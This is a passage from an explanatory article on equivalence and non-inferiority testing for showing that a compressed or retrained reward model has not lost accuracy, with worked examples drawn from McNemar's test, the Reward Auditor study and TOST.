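# Demonstrating that a reward model is not degraded: equivalence and non-inferiority testing

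## What is a reward model, and in what ways can it get worse?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, meant to reflect how good people would judge it to be. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to choose among their answers. They often compress reward models to make them cheaper to run, retrain them on fresh data or move them to new software, and afterwards they usually want to claim that the model has lost nothing important. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests, both routine in drug trials, are statistical methods for supporting such claims. A non-inferiority test can support the claim that the changed model is either no worse than the original or worse by less than a margin fixed in advance. An equivalence test can support the claim that the two models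 differ by less than such a margin in either direction.

### What the score is for

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual steps. A developer first trains a language model to imitate good example answers, then samples pairs of answers from it. Human annotators pick the better answer in each pair, and the developer trains the reward model on these choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human looks at most of these new answers. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the policy moves far from its starting point, because the reward model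 has learned only from answers the language model wrote at that point.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and does not change the language model. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first. If compression raised the third score from 0.5 to 0.71, the user would get the third answer instead. Best-of-n sampling depends only on which answer scores highest, but RLHF also depends on the sizes of the scores, because the training algorithm uses the numbers themselves.

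### From scores to preferences

A raw score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. What gives it a meaning is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same probability, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gap, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

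Two measures of quality follow from it. Both need preference pairs, which are prompts with two responses, one of them labelled better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled-better response higher. Guessing gives 50%, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Preference confidence is the probability that the formula gives to the labelled-better response. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability to test for damage.

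Preference confidence can fall without any change in pairwise accuracy. Suppose A is the labelled-better response in the example above, and that after compression the scores are 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B. Preference confidence has dropped from 0.73 to 0.55, but A still scores higher, so pairwise accuracy is unchanged. If the scores change further, to 1.4 for A and 1.5 for B, confidence falls to about 0.48 and the model gets the pair wrong. The 0.73 is not the share of people who would agree. Lambert's lecture calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and a reward model can give high confidence to the wrong response.

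### Three comparisons behind the word "degraded"

Calling a reward model degraded means comparing it with a reference, which is the reward model or condition that serves as the standard. The candidate is the model or condition that may be worse than the reference. People who work on reward models use "degraded" for at least three such comparisons, which differ in their reference and in the kind of data they produce.

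**Altered inputs.** The model stays the same, but its input changes. For example, the prompt may contain typos or stray quotation marks, or the response may be in a different format or language. The reference is the model's performance on the original preference pairs, and the candidate is the same model's performance on the altered ones. Each altered pair comes from one original pair, so the results can be matched one to one, which statisticians call paired data. The comparison only makes sense if the label is still correct after the alteration. It normally is after a typo in the prompt, but may not be after a rewrite that introduces an error into the better response.

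**A changed model.** Here the inputs stay the same, but the model has been compressed, retrained, or moved to different software. The old version is the reference and the new one is the candidate. Both score the same preference pairs, so the data are again paired. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed eight reward models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, then compared the verdicts before and after on 2,985 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the 4-bit format.

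**A new distribution.** As RLHF changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers less and less like those it was trained on. The reference is its performance on answers from the starting policy, and the candidate is its performance on answers from the current one. The two sets contain different answers with separate labels, so the data are not paired, although a developer who reuses the same prompts can match results by prompt. A fall in accuracy is also harder to interpret than in the other two comparisons, because the reward model may be misjudging unfamiliar text, or the answers in the new pairs may be closer in quality than those in the old ones.

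Ackermann and colleagues show harm from this drift directly only in a toy problem, where the "answers" are points on a plane and the reward model is a tiny network. The reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward first rose and then declined. Their evidence from language models is less direct. When they retrained the reward model with extra weight on the kinds of answers the current policy writes, the share of a small summarising model's outputs that beat a reference summary, as judged by a larger reward model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. This is consistent with drift having done harm, but their method also re-anchors the penalty for moving away from the starting point. In a separate breakdown with a single training run per variant, re-anchoring alone accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained.

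*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), however, describes training runs in which the reward never became too high. The problems had an answer key, so the correctness of all 25,600 sampled answers per run was known. The gap between reward and correctness stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 training steps, so the reward was slightly too low throughout. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) is about right in saying that drift can make scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Drift is therefore a reason to measure again, and a developer who has not done so cannot assume either that the reward model has degraded or that it has not.

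### When the number moves by itself

A reward model's benchmark score can change even when the model and inputs stay the same. The RewardBench team offers a command-line tool that scores a reward model on any preference dataset. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter post from the benchmark's maintainers, describes a user who ran the tool three times on one model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, and one dataset, UltraFeedback. The user changed only the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once, which should not affect the score. Accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of one, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three.

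All three figures are worse than guessing, but the spread between them matters more here. A developer who had compressed this model between the run with batches of one and the run with batches of three would have concluded that compression raised accuracy by five points, or lowered it by five points if the runs had been in the opposite order.

The maintainers traced part of the spread to how the software cut long texts and padded short ones, and part to a wrong chat template, the markup that separates a user's words from the model's. With both problems fixed, accuracy on 985 prompts stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 at four different batch sizes. DeBERTa, a different type of model, had a more obvious fault. It gave five copies of the same text in a single batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74.

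Results still varied somewhat after the repairs, and the post calls an error of 1–3% unavoidable on most results of this kind. It also suggests that models with wide score gaps should give steadier results, which is reasonable, but its own reruns barely support this. Across batch sizes, the result for the model with the widest average gap changed by 1.1 points, and the result for the repaired beaver model, whose average gap was close to zero, changed by 0.9.

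A difference between two accuracies may therefore come from the reward model, the measurement set-up, or chance in which preference pairs the benchmark includes. Statistics can account for chance, but keeping the set-up identical is an engineering task.

### The paired table and the vocabulary of tests

The pairs in a benchmark are a sample of all the pairs a reward model could be given, and another sample would have produced somewhat different accuracies. When two models judge the same pairs, a test of the difference in their accuracies needs only four counts. The counts below are for a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with the 16-bit version as the reference and a version in the 4-bit format NF4 as the candidate. Shewale and colleagues report the two counts for pairs on which the versions disagree, and the other two can be calculated from the accuracies.

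| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 2,579 (both right) | 60 (only the reference right) |
| **Reference wrong** | 59 (only the candidate right) | 287 (both wrong) |

The reference is right on 2,639 of the 2,985 pairs (88.41%), and the candidate is right on 2,638 (88.38%). On 119 pairs, exactly one version is right. These pairs are called discordant, and their share of the total, 4.0%, is the discordance rate. The candidate alone is right on 59 of them and the reference alone on 60, so the difference in accuracy is (59 − 60) / 2,985, or −0.03 percentage points. The remaining pairs, where both versions are right or both are wrong, cancel out of the difference.

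The standard error of the −0.03 point estimate is its typical distance from the true value due to sampling chance. For a paired difference this close to zero, it is roughly the square root of the discordant count divided by the number of pairs, which here is √119 / 2,985, or 0.37 points. Testing both versions on the same pairs prevents one version from getting more hard pairs than the other by chance. If the developer had used separate sets of 2,985 pairs each, the standard error would have been about 0.83 points.

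The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here runs from a loss of 0.75 points to a gain of 0.68. The "95%" means that if many researchers drew fresh samples and built intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

Researchers use a significance test to decide whether the data give grounds to reject a statement called the null hypothesis. Most evaluations of reward models use a detection test, whose null hypothesis is "no degradation". The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and call the result significant.

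McNemar's test is the usual choice for paired right-or-wrong data. It assumes that if compression made no difference to accuracy, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version. A split of 60 to 59 is as even as 119 discordant pairs allow, so every possible split is at least as uneven and the p-value is 1.00. When Shewale and colleagues put the same reward model into another 4-bit format, FP4, the split was 136 to 72 against the compressed version. If compression made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

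Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It may reject a true null hypothesis, which is a type I error and, in a detection test, a false alarm. The 0.05 threshold keeps the rate of false alarms to 5% or less. The test may also fail to reject a false null hypothesis, a type II error, so that a real loss goes unnoticed. The threshold does not limit the rate of type II errors. The relevant measure for these is power, the probability that a test reaches its positive verdict when the claim it is meant to support is true. For a detection test, that claim is that something has changed.

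Power depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose compression truly lowers accuracy by one percentage point and 4% of pairs are discordant. McNemar's test would detect the loss about three times in four with 2,985 pairs, but only about one time in five with 500.

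## Why is "no significant degradation" not evidence that a reward model is sound?

With only 500 preference pairs, as in the last example, McNemar's test misses a one-point loss of accuracy about 80% of the time, and the developer reports "no significant degradation". If compression had done no harm, the developer would report the same thing at least 95% of the time. The report is therefore almost as likely for a damaged model as for an undamaged one. If these were the only two possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, the report would lower the probability of damage from 50% to about 46%.

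With 2,985 pairs, the same calculation gives 21%. So a non-significant result can provide some evidence, but how much depends on the amount of data and the size of loss that matters. A developer who reports only "no significant degradation" gives neither figure.

### The error in medicine

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the classic short statement of the problem. Altman and Bland, both medical statisticians, objected to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. They wrote that such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference.

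Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had existed, they would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the usual rate of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

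The same mistake can hide a benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but only five had significant results on their own, and doctors were slow to recognise the value of streptokinase.

The reasoning fails because a large p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if nothing had changed. The same data might be just as unsurprising if accuracy had fallen by two points, and the p-value doesn't measure that. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns biologists that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. Researchers still make this mistake. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* discusses a laboratory study of viruses in wild salmon in which researchers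 rejected three hypotheses about the harmful effects of infection because their results were not significant.

### Why calculating power afterwards doesn't help

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call it "fundamentally flawed" to interpret a non-significant result by calculating the test's power after the fact. A developer might do this to argue that the test had high power and so would probably have caught any real loss. The calculation usually assumes that the true loss equals the loss seen in the data, and gives how often a test would detect a loss of that size.

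This "observed power" is just the p-value in another form, as the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z − 1.645, where z is the estimated loss divided by its standard error. A p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of 50%, 0.20 gives 21%, and 0.60 gives 3%. Observed power is therefore below 50% for every non-significant result, so it can never give the developer the reassurance they want. Among non-significant results, observed power is highest when the p-value is just above 0.05, which is when the evidence of harm is strongest.

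Some statisticians do see a use for power calculations on finished studies. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis ("power calculations")* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, disagrees with the statistician Stephen Senn, who had called power irrelevant to interpreting them. The calculation isn't circular if the effect size comes from outside the data. The 5% figure for the octreotide trial uses the difference that the researchers had considered worthwhile, and it shows that the trial had little chance of detecting it. But such a calculation doesn't use the study's results, while a confidence interval uses them to show which losses are still plausible.

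### How Reward Auditor works

The most developed statistical test for damage to reward models, Reward Auditor, is a detection test. Zang and colleagues built it to check whether a reward model can handle altered inputs. They call a reward model "suitable" under an alteration if its average preference confidence falls by no more than a margin, m.

They use ten alterations. Five change the prompt in ways a user might: extra quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five change the responses by swapping in synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or translating it into a longer, formatted version.

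The preference pairs come from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to test whether reward models notice small errors. In the chat subset, the better response is a correct answer written by GPT-4o, and the worse response is the same answer with factual errors inserted. Other subsets cover mathematics, code and safety.

For each pair, Reward Auditor calculates how much preference confidence drops after the alteration, counting a rise as a negative drop. It divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get the standardised effect. An effect of 0.5 means that the average drop is half the standard deviation.

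The p-value comes from a paired permutation test. If the alteration made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" would be interchangeable, and each drop would be as likely to have a minus sign as a plus sign. The program therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the test statistic each time. If B is the number of random versions, and c of them have a statistic at least as large as the real one, then

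p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

This method does not require the drops to be normally distributed, which is useful because Zang and colleagues found that they often aren't. The null hypothesis is that the alteration changes nothing. The researchers reject a reward model's suitability only if the p-value is below the significance level and the standardised effect exceeds m.

### What the audit found

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models and write that 21 of them failed on both altered prompts and altered responses in the chat subset. In their results table, however, only 15 models, still a majority, have significance marks for at least one altered prompt and at least one altered response. Seven have marks only for altered responses, and four have none. Translating the responses significantly lowered confidence for 22 of the 26 models.

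They then tested whether these weaknesses matter in training. They used five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. With each, they trained two policies from the same starting model, one under ordinary conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers on 100 prompts. The higher the reward model's risk score, the less often the policy trained under altered conditions won. The Spearman correlation between risk score and win rate was −0.881, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.

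This is encouraging, but the correlation probably overstates how well the risk score would rank reward models in general, because the study left out models with mid-range scores. If the score separated the five good models from the five bad ones perfectly but was useless for ranking models within each group, the correlation would still average −0.76. The study supports the claim that very high and very low scores have different consequences, but it provides much less evidence about two models with similar scores.

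Zang and colleagues also make an absence-of-evidence error in the same experiment. They correlated the change in each reward model's pairwise accuracy with the policies' win rates, and they present the result (−0.261, p = 0.467) as a sign that accuracy is a poor predictor of win rate. With ten models, a rough 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.44, so accuracy could be a fairly good predictor or a useless one. They had also picked the ten models for their extreme risk scores, which favoured the risk score in the comparison.

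### A reward model passes by default

Reward Auditor considers a reward model suitable unless the data show degradation. It doesn't require evidence that degradation is absent, so a model is more likely to pass when there is too little data to detect it. With four preference pairs, there are only 16 ways to assign the signs, so the p-value would be about 1/16, or 0.0625, even if an alteration ruined the model's confidence on all four. Because that is above 0.05, every reward model would pass.

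Zang and colleagues defend their null hypothesis as a deliberate choice for a diagnostic tool, arguing that there is nothing to fix if an alteration has no effect or improves confidence. That is a fair defence of a method for finding faults, but a reward model can also go unflagged because the test missed harm from the alteration that does need fixing.

The margin m specifies how much loss is tolerable, but in this rule it only makes failure harder. A model with a small p-value can still pass if its effect is no greater than m. The rule does not require the data to exclude a loss larger than m.

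The definition and the rule also apply m to different quantities. In the definition, m is a drop in average confidence, so 0.05 means five percentage points, but in the rule it is a limit on the standardised effect. Suppose confidence falls by 0.01 on average and the standard deviation of the drops is 0.04. The average drop is well within a margin of 0.05, but the standardised effect is 0.25, five times the margin. A limit chosen for the standardised scale can instead be too lenient. With a limit of 0.2, a model whose confidence fell by six percentage points on average would pass if the standard deviation were 0.40, because its standardised effect would be 0.15.

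The published results do not depend on m, because the paper's algorithm does not take it as an input and the marks in the table reflect only p-values. A model has no mark if the researchers did not find significant harm.

### Re-reading the models that passed

The published numbers allow a more useful reading. The standard error of a standardised effect is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, as long as the effect is small. An approximate upper bound on the true effect is therefore

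upper bound = estimated effect + 1.645/√N

The multiplier is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because only errors in one direction matter here. If the true effect were larger than this bound, an estimate as low as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues give two sizes for the chat subset, 129 pairs in their table of statistics and 183 in their text. The audit's significance marks fit 129 better, because p-values fall below 0.01 starting at an effect of about 0.205, as expected with 129 pairs. The bound is 0.145 above the estimate with N = 129 and would be 0.122 above it with 183.

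The four results below are all from the chat subset, and none has a significance mark.

| Reward model | Alteration | Estimated effect | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | Spaces around punctuation | −0.135 | 0.010 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Spaces around punctuation | −0.001 | 0.144 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Random web link | 0.186 | 0.331 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Translation into a longer, formatted version | 0.192 | 0.337 |

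The Starling result is good evidence that extra spaces do the model almost no harm, at least on this scale. The bottom two results are closer to evidence of damage. Their upper bounds are well above effects that were marked for other models, such as the 0.214 for extra spaces with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

The last model in the table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, is one of the four that passed the chat audit with no marks. Yet all ten of its estimated effects are in the direction of harm. The ten tests share the same original pairs, so they are not independent, but the pattern still suggests that the alterations affect the model. An effect of 0.192 on 129 pairs would normally have a p-value of about 0.015. It probably has no mark because Zang and colleagues correct for running many tests, which reduces false alarms but also makes it easier for a model to pass.

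The same model's results on mathematics show how much statistical significance depends on sample size. Translating the mathematics responses had an estimated effect of 0.124, which was marked as significant at p < 0.01. The estimated effect in chat was larger, at 0.182, but was not marked as significant. The mathematics subset has 529 pairs, about four times as many as the chat subset.

More data can also make a pass more convincing. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally robust on mathematics, where 16 of the 26 have no marks. With 529 pairs, the upper bound is only 0.072 above the estimate, and none of those 16 models has an upper bound above about 0.18. Their conclusion has reasonable support because the bounds are this low, not because the marks are missing.

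### The same verdict on 25,000 items

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) also uses a detection test, but on far more data. It tests whether compression or a change of software has made a language model less accurate. The method would work equally well on preference pairs, because a reward model's answer on each pair is also either right or wrong.

They use an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test. Let b be the number of items that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the changed model gets right. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Because this version tests only for losses, it is more sensitive to them than the two-sided version.

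Kübler and colleagues first applied it to changes that should make no difference. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then ran the identical command again. They also tried different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, and an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items still changed from right to wrong or the reverse. This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and over a long calculation this can change an answer. In the identical rerun, 328 of the 331 changes were on mathematics problems.

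The table gives their results for three of these lossless variants and two compressed ones, with gains shown as negative losses. FP8 stores numbers in an 8-bit format. The model in the last row keeps its original weights but uses 8 bits for the key-value cache, where it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed.

| Variant | Only original right | Only variant right | Estimated loss (points) | Standard error | Flagged |
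|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.07 | No |
| One processor instead of eight | 302 | 305 | −0.01 | 0.10 | No |
| Older processor type | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.10 | No |
| FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.19 | No |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.19 | Yes |

The two compressed variants have similar discordance rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the test distinguishes them because only the second has a lopsided split. Simpler rules would not distinguish them. A rule that rejects any model with more than 5% of its answers changed would reject both, and a rule that tolerates any accuracy loss up to two points would accept both.

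For FP8, the upper bound on the loss is −0.04 + 1.645 × 0.19, or about 0.27 percentage points. This is good evidence that FP8 lowers this model's accuracy by less than 0.3 points across the six benchmarks combined. The evidence comes from the estimate and its standard error, not from the p-value of 0.60, which a study of 50 items could also have produced.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 in the chat audit and the FP8 version of Llama 3.1 8B thus both received the verdict "not flagged". On the standardised scale, the upper bound is about 0.009 for the FP8 model and 0.337 for the reward model's worst chat result, which is nearly forty times as large. The comparison is rough because one study measures accuracy and the other measures confidence.

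Even the FP8 bound covers only the combined score. On the 5,000 mathematics problems, the compressed model missed 424 that the original got right and solved 377 that the original got wrong. The estimated loss is 0.94 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 1.9, so someone using the model for mathematics could not rely on the combined figure of 0.27.

Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy, and they publish standard errors so that readers can judge. They are less careful in an appendix on another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which they tested on two benchmarks, one with only 30 problems. They call an unflagged version with an 8-bit cache "effectively lossless". It scored 0.16 points below the baseline, but rerunning the baseline had moved the score by 0.47 points. The result is consistent with no loss, but without a standard error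 readers cannot tell how large the loss could be.

### What detection tests are good for

A detection test is the right tool for finding faults. When it flags a model, the result is evidence of a fault because the test is designed to make false alarms rare. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same compressed model in different software, which suggested a bug in the serving software. Reward Auditor's flags are useful in the same way. A developer who learns that translation badly disturbs a reward model knows what to investigate, even without a precise upper bound on the degradation.

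Detection tests can also flag losses too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues flagged Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache, which lost an estimated 0.29 points. They also flagged a compressed version of the 8B model that had lost only 0.11 points overall. That overall difference was not significant, but they combine the six benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05. On one benchmark, the original was right on 17 items that the compressed model got wrong, and the compressed model was right on 4 that the original got wrong. Whether such losses matter depends on what the developer gains in exchange, and Kübler and colleagues say that a model with some loss can still be useful.

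With enough data, a detection test will flag almost any loss. If 4% of items were discordant, a loss of 0.033 percentage points would be significant with a million items. This gives developers an incentive to test less, because thorough testing risks a failure over a trivial loss, and a model tested on only a few dozen pairs will probably pass even if its loss is serious. A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive. Its null hypothesis is that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and a developer with too little data cannot reject it.

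## How do non-inferiority and equivalence tests put the burden of proof on the claim?

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptable, and the developer needs data to overturn it. Let d be the candidate's true accuracy minus the reference's, so that a loss makes d negative. Let m be the margin, the smallest loss that would count as material. The hypotheses are

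H₀: d ≤ −m (the candidate is worse by the margin or more)

H₁: d > −m (any loss is smaller than the margin)

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set out the test for two models that classify the same items. If d̂ is the estimated difference and SE its standard error, the test statistic is

T = (d̂ + m) / SE

T is the number of standard errors by which the estimate exceeds −m. If T is above 1.645, the developer rejects H₀ at the 5% level and the reward model passes. A model that had lost exactly m would pass by chance in about 5% of samples, and one that had lost more would pass less often.

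Rearranging the condition gives d̂ − 1.645 × SE > −m. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound on the change, so the claim passes when even the largest loss consistent with the data is smaller than the margin m.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test has to rule out a material gain as well as a material loss:

H₀: d ≤ −m or d ≥ m

H₁: −m < d < m

The standard procedure is known as TOST, short for two one-sided tests. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined it as a way of showing that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. It splits H₀ into its two halves and tests each at the 5% level. The claim of equivalence passes only if both tests reject:

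(d̂ + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − d̂) / SE > 1.645

Rearranged, these conditions become

d̂ − 1.645 × SE > −m and d̂ + 1.645 × SE < m

The two left-hand sides are the ends of an interval that extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is a 90% confidence interval. TOST at the 5% level therefore gives the same verdict as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and m. (With small samples of continuous measurements, a slightly larger number from the t distribution replaces 1.645.)

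Using a 90% interval instead of the usual 95% still limits wrong passes to at most 5%. The error rates of the two 5% tests don't add up to 10%, because the true difference can't be below −m and above m at once. If d is exactly −m, the candidate passes the test for loss 5% of the time, and it must also pass the test for gain, which can only lower that figure. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for computing researchers, asks for a 95% interval inside the margins, a stricter rule that allows at most 2.5% of wrong passes.

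Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, was arguing against the "power approach", which drug researchers commonly used at the time. They declared two products equivalent if the difference was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. This is stricter than requiring only non-significance, but products can fail because the study is more precise. In Schuirmann's example, the study is small, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the power approach, the products are equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the difference is then significant. TOST gives the opposite result in both cases, because the upper end of its interval is about 20.9 with the larger standard error, which is outside the margin, and 13.6 with the smaller one, which is inside it.

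The power approach also does not limit the rate of wrong passes to 5%. Schuirmann calculated a worst-case rate of 6% for a study with 12 subjects and about 10% for one with 40 degrees of freedom, and the worst case rises towards 20% as studies grow. With TOST, the rate never exceeds the level the researcher chose.

TOST is conservative when data are scarce, and if 1.645 standard errors exceed the margin, no observed difference can pass. Some statisticians consider this wasteful. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, recommend a more powerful "optimal test" for very small samples, which also limits wrong passes to 5%. But it can declare equivalence at any margin, however small, if the observed difference is close enough to zero. Schuirmann objected to a similar feature in an earlier proposal, under which a study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would have had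 a combined p-value of 0.04. "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," he wrote. His position seems right for certifying a reward model, since a developer who can't rule out a material loss or a material gain has not shown equivalence.

### Which claim a reward model needs

Non-inferiority is enough when the developer would welcome an improvement, as when a compressed reward model will only pick the best of several answers. Such a model could fail an equivalence test by improving too much. With a margin of 2 points, a candidate whose confidence interval ran from a gain of 1 point to a gain of 3 would pass non-inferiority but fail equivalence.

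Equivalence matters when something else depends on the scores staying the same. Suppose a developer keeps only training examples that score above 2.0, and compression adds 0.3 to every score. Pairwise accuracy and preference confidence don't change, but more examples pass the threshold. Similarly, if the developer swaps reward models during an RLHF run and the new scores are twice as spread out, the penalty for moving away from the starting model has half its former weight relative to the reward.

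In both cases the developer has to test either the scores themselves or the share of responses above the threshold for equivalence. Equivalent accuracy would not be enough. The two margins can differ. For example, the developer of a filter for dangerous content might accept a 3-point rise in the share of responses rejected but only a 1-point fall.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer compresses a reward model and runs both versions on 2,000 preference pairs. Only the reference is right on 62 pairs, and only the candidate is right on 50. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of pairs, the estimated change is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

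SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The second column shows a smaller test of the same kind, with 400 pairs. Changes are in percentage points.

| | 2,000 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reference right | 62 | 12 |
| Only the candidate right | 50 | 10 |
| Estimated change | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Standard error | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| One-sided McNemar p-value (null: no degradation) | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 90% interval for the change | −1.47 to +0.27 | −2.43 to +1.43 |
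| Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | Passes (p = 0.004) | Inconclusive (p = 0.10) |
| Non-inferiority, 1-point margin | Inconclusive (p = 0.22) | Inconclusive (p = 0.33) |

With 2,000 pairs, the claim passes at a 2-point margin because the lower end of the interval, −1.47, is above −2. It doesn't pass at a 1-point margin, but that result is inconclusive rather than proof of harm, because the data are also compatible with a small gain. To show a loss of more than 1 point, the whole interval would have to lie below −1.

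The 400-pair study looks more reassuring under the detection test, with a p-value of 0.42 instead of 0.15, and its estimated loss is slightly smaller. But its interval extends to a loss of 2.43 points, so the claim no longer passes at the 2-point margin. With 22 discordant pairs out of 400, the candidate needed at least a tie, 11 to 11, to pass.

The interval also gives the smallest margin at which each claim would have passed, 1.47 points and 2.43 points, so readers can check the claims against a different margin. But if a developer chose a margin of 1.5 points after seeing the first interval, the 5% limit on wrong passes would no longer hold, which is one reason to justify the margin beforehand.

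### Different, equivalent, both or neither

A detection test and an equivalence test have different null hypotheses, so a developer can run both on the same data and get any of four combinations of results. The table shows each combination, using a 2-point margin chosen only for illustration. Two rows use the reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B that Shewale and colleagues compressed. A third uses the Llama 3.1 8B language model that Kübler and colleagues tested with an 8-bit key-value cache, and the fourth uses the invented 400-pair study.

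| Comparison | 90% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in NF4 | −0.63 to +0.57 | No | Yes |
| Language model with 8-bit cache | −1.10 to −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model in FP4 | −2.94 to −1.35 | Yes | Not shown |
| Invented study, 400 pairs | −2.43 to +1.43 | No | Not shown |

A detection test alone would not distinguish the NF4 model's result from the invented study's. The FP4 model has clearly lost accuracy, but the data are not enough to tell whether the loss exceeds 2 points.

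The 8-bit cache reduces the model's accuracy, but by less than the margin, a combination that people find strange. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* describes it as counter-intuitive to conclude both that an effect is not zero and that the treatments are equivalent. Campbell and Lakens (2020), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, call such a result "significant yet not meaningful", which seems the better reading.

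The order of the tests can affect the conclusion. Campbell and Lakens describe conditional equivalence testing, in which researchers run the detection test first and run the second test only if they find no significant difference. Under that scheme, the 8-bit cache would count as a change and would not get the second test. A developer who wants to know whether a loss is tolerable should run the non-inferiority test regardless of the detection test's result.

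### Few discordant pairs, or related ones

The standard error in the worked example becomes unreliable when few pairs are discordant. Suppose two models agree on all 100 pairs in a test. Then b and c are both zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The claim passes at any margin, even though a loss of 1 point could easily go undetected in 100 pairs.

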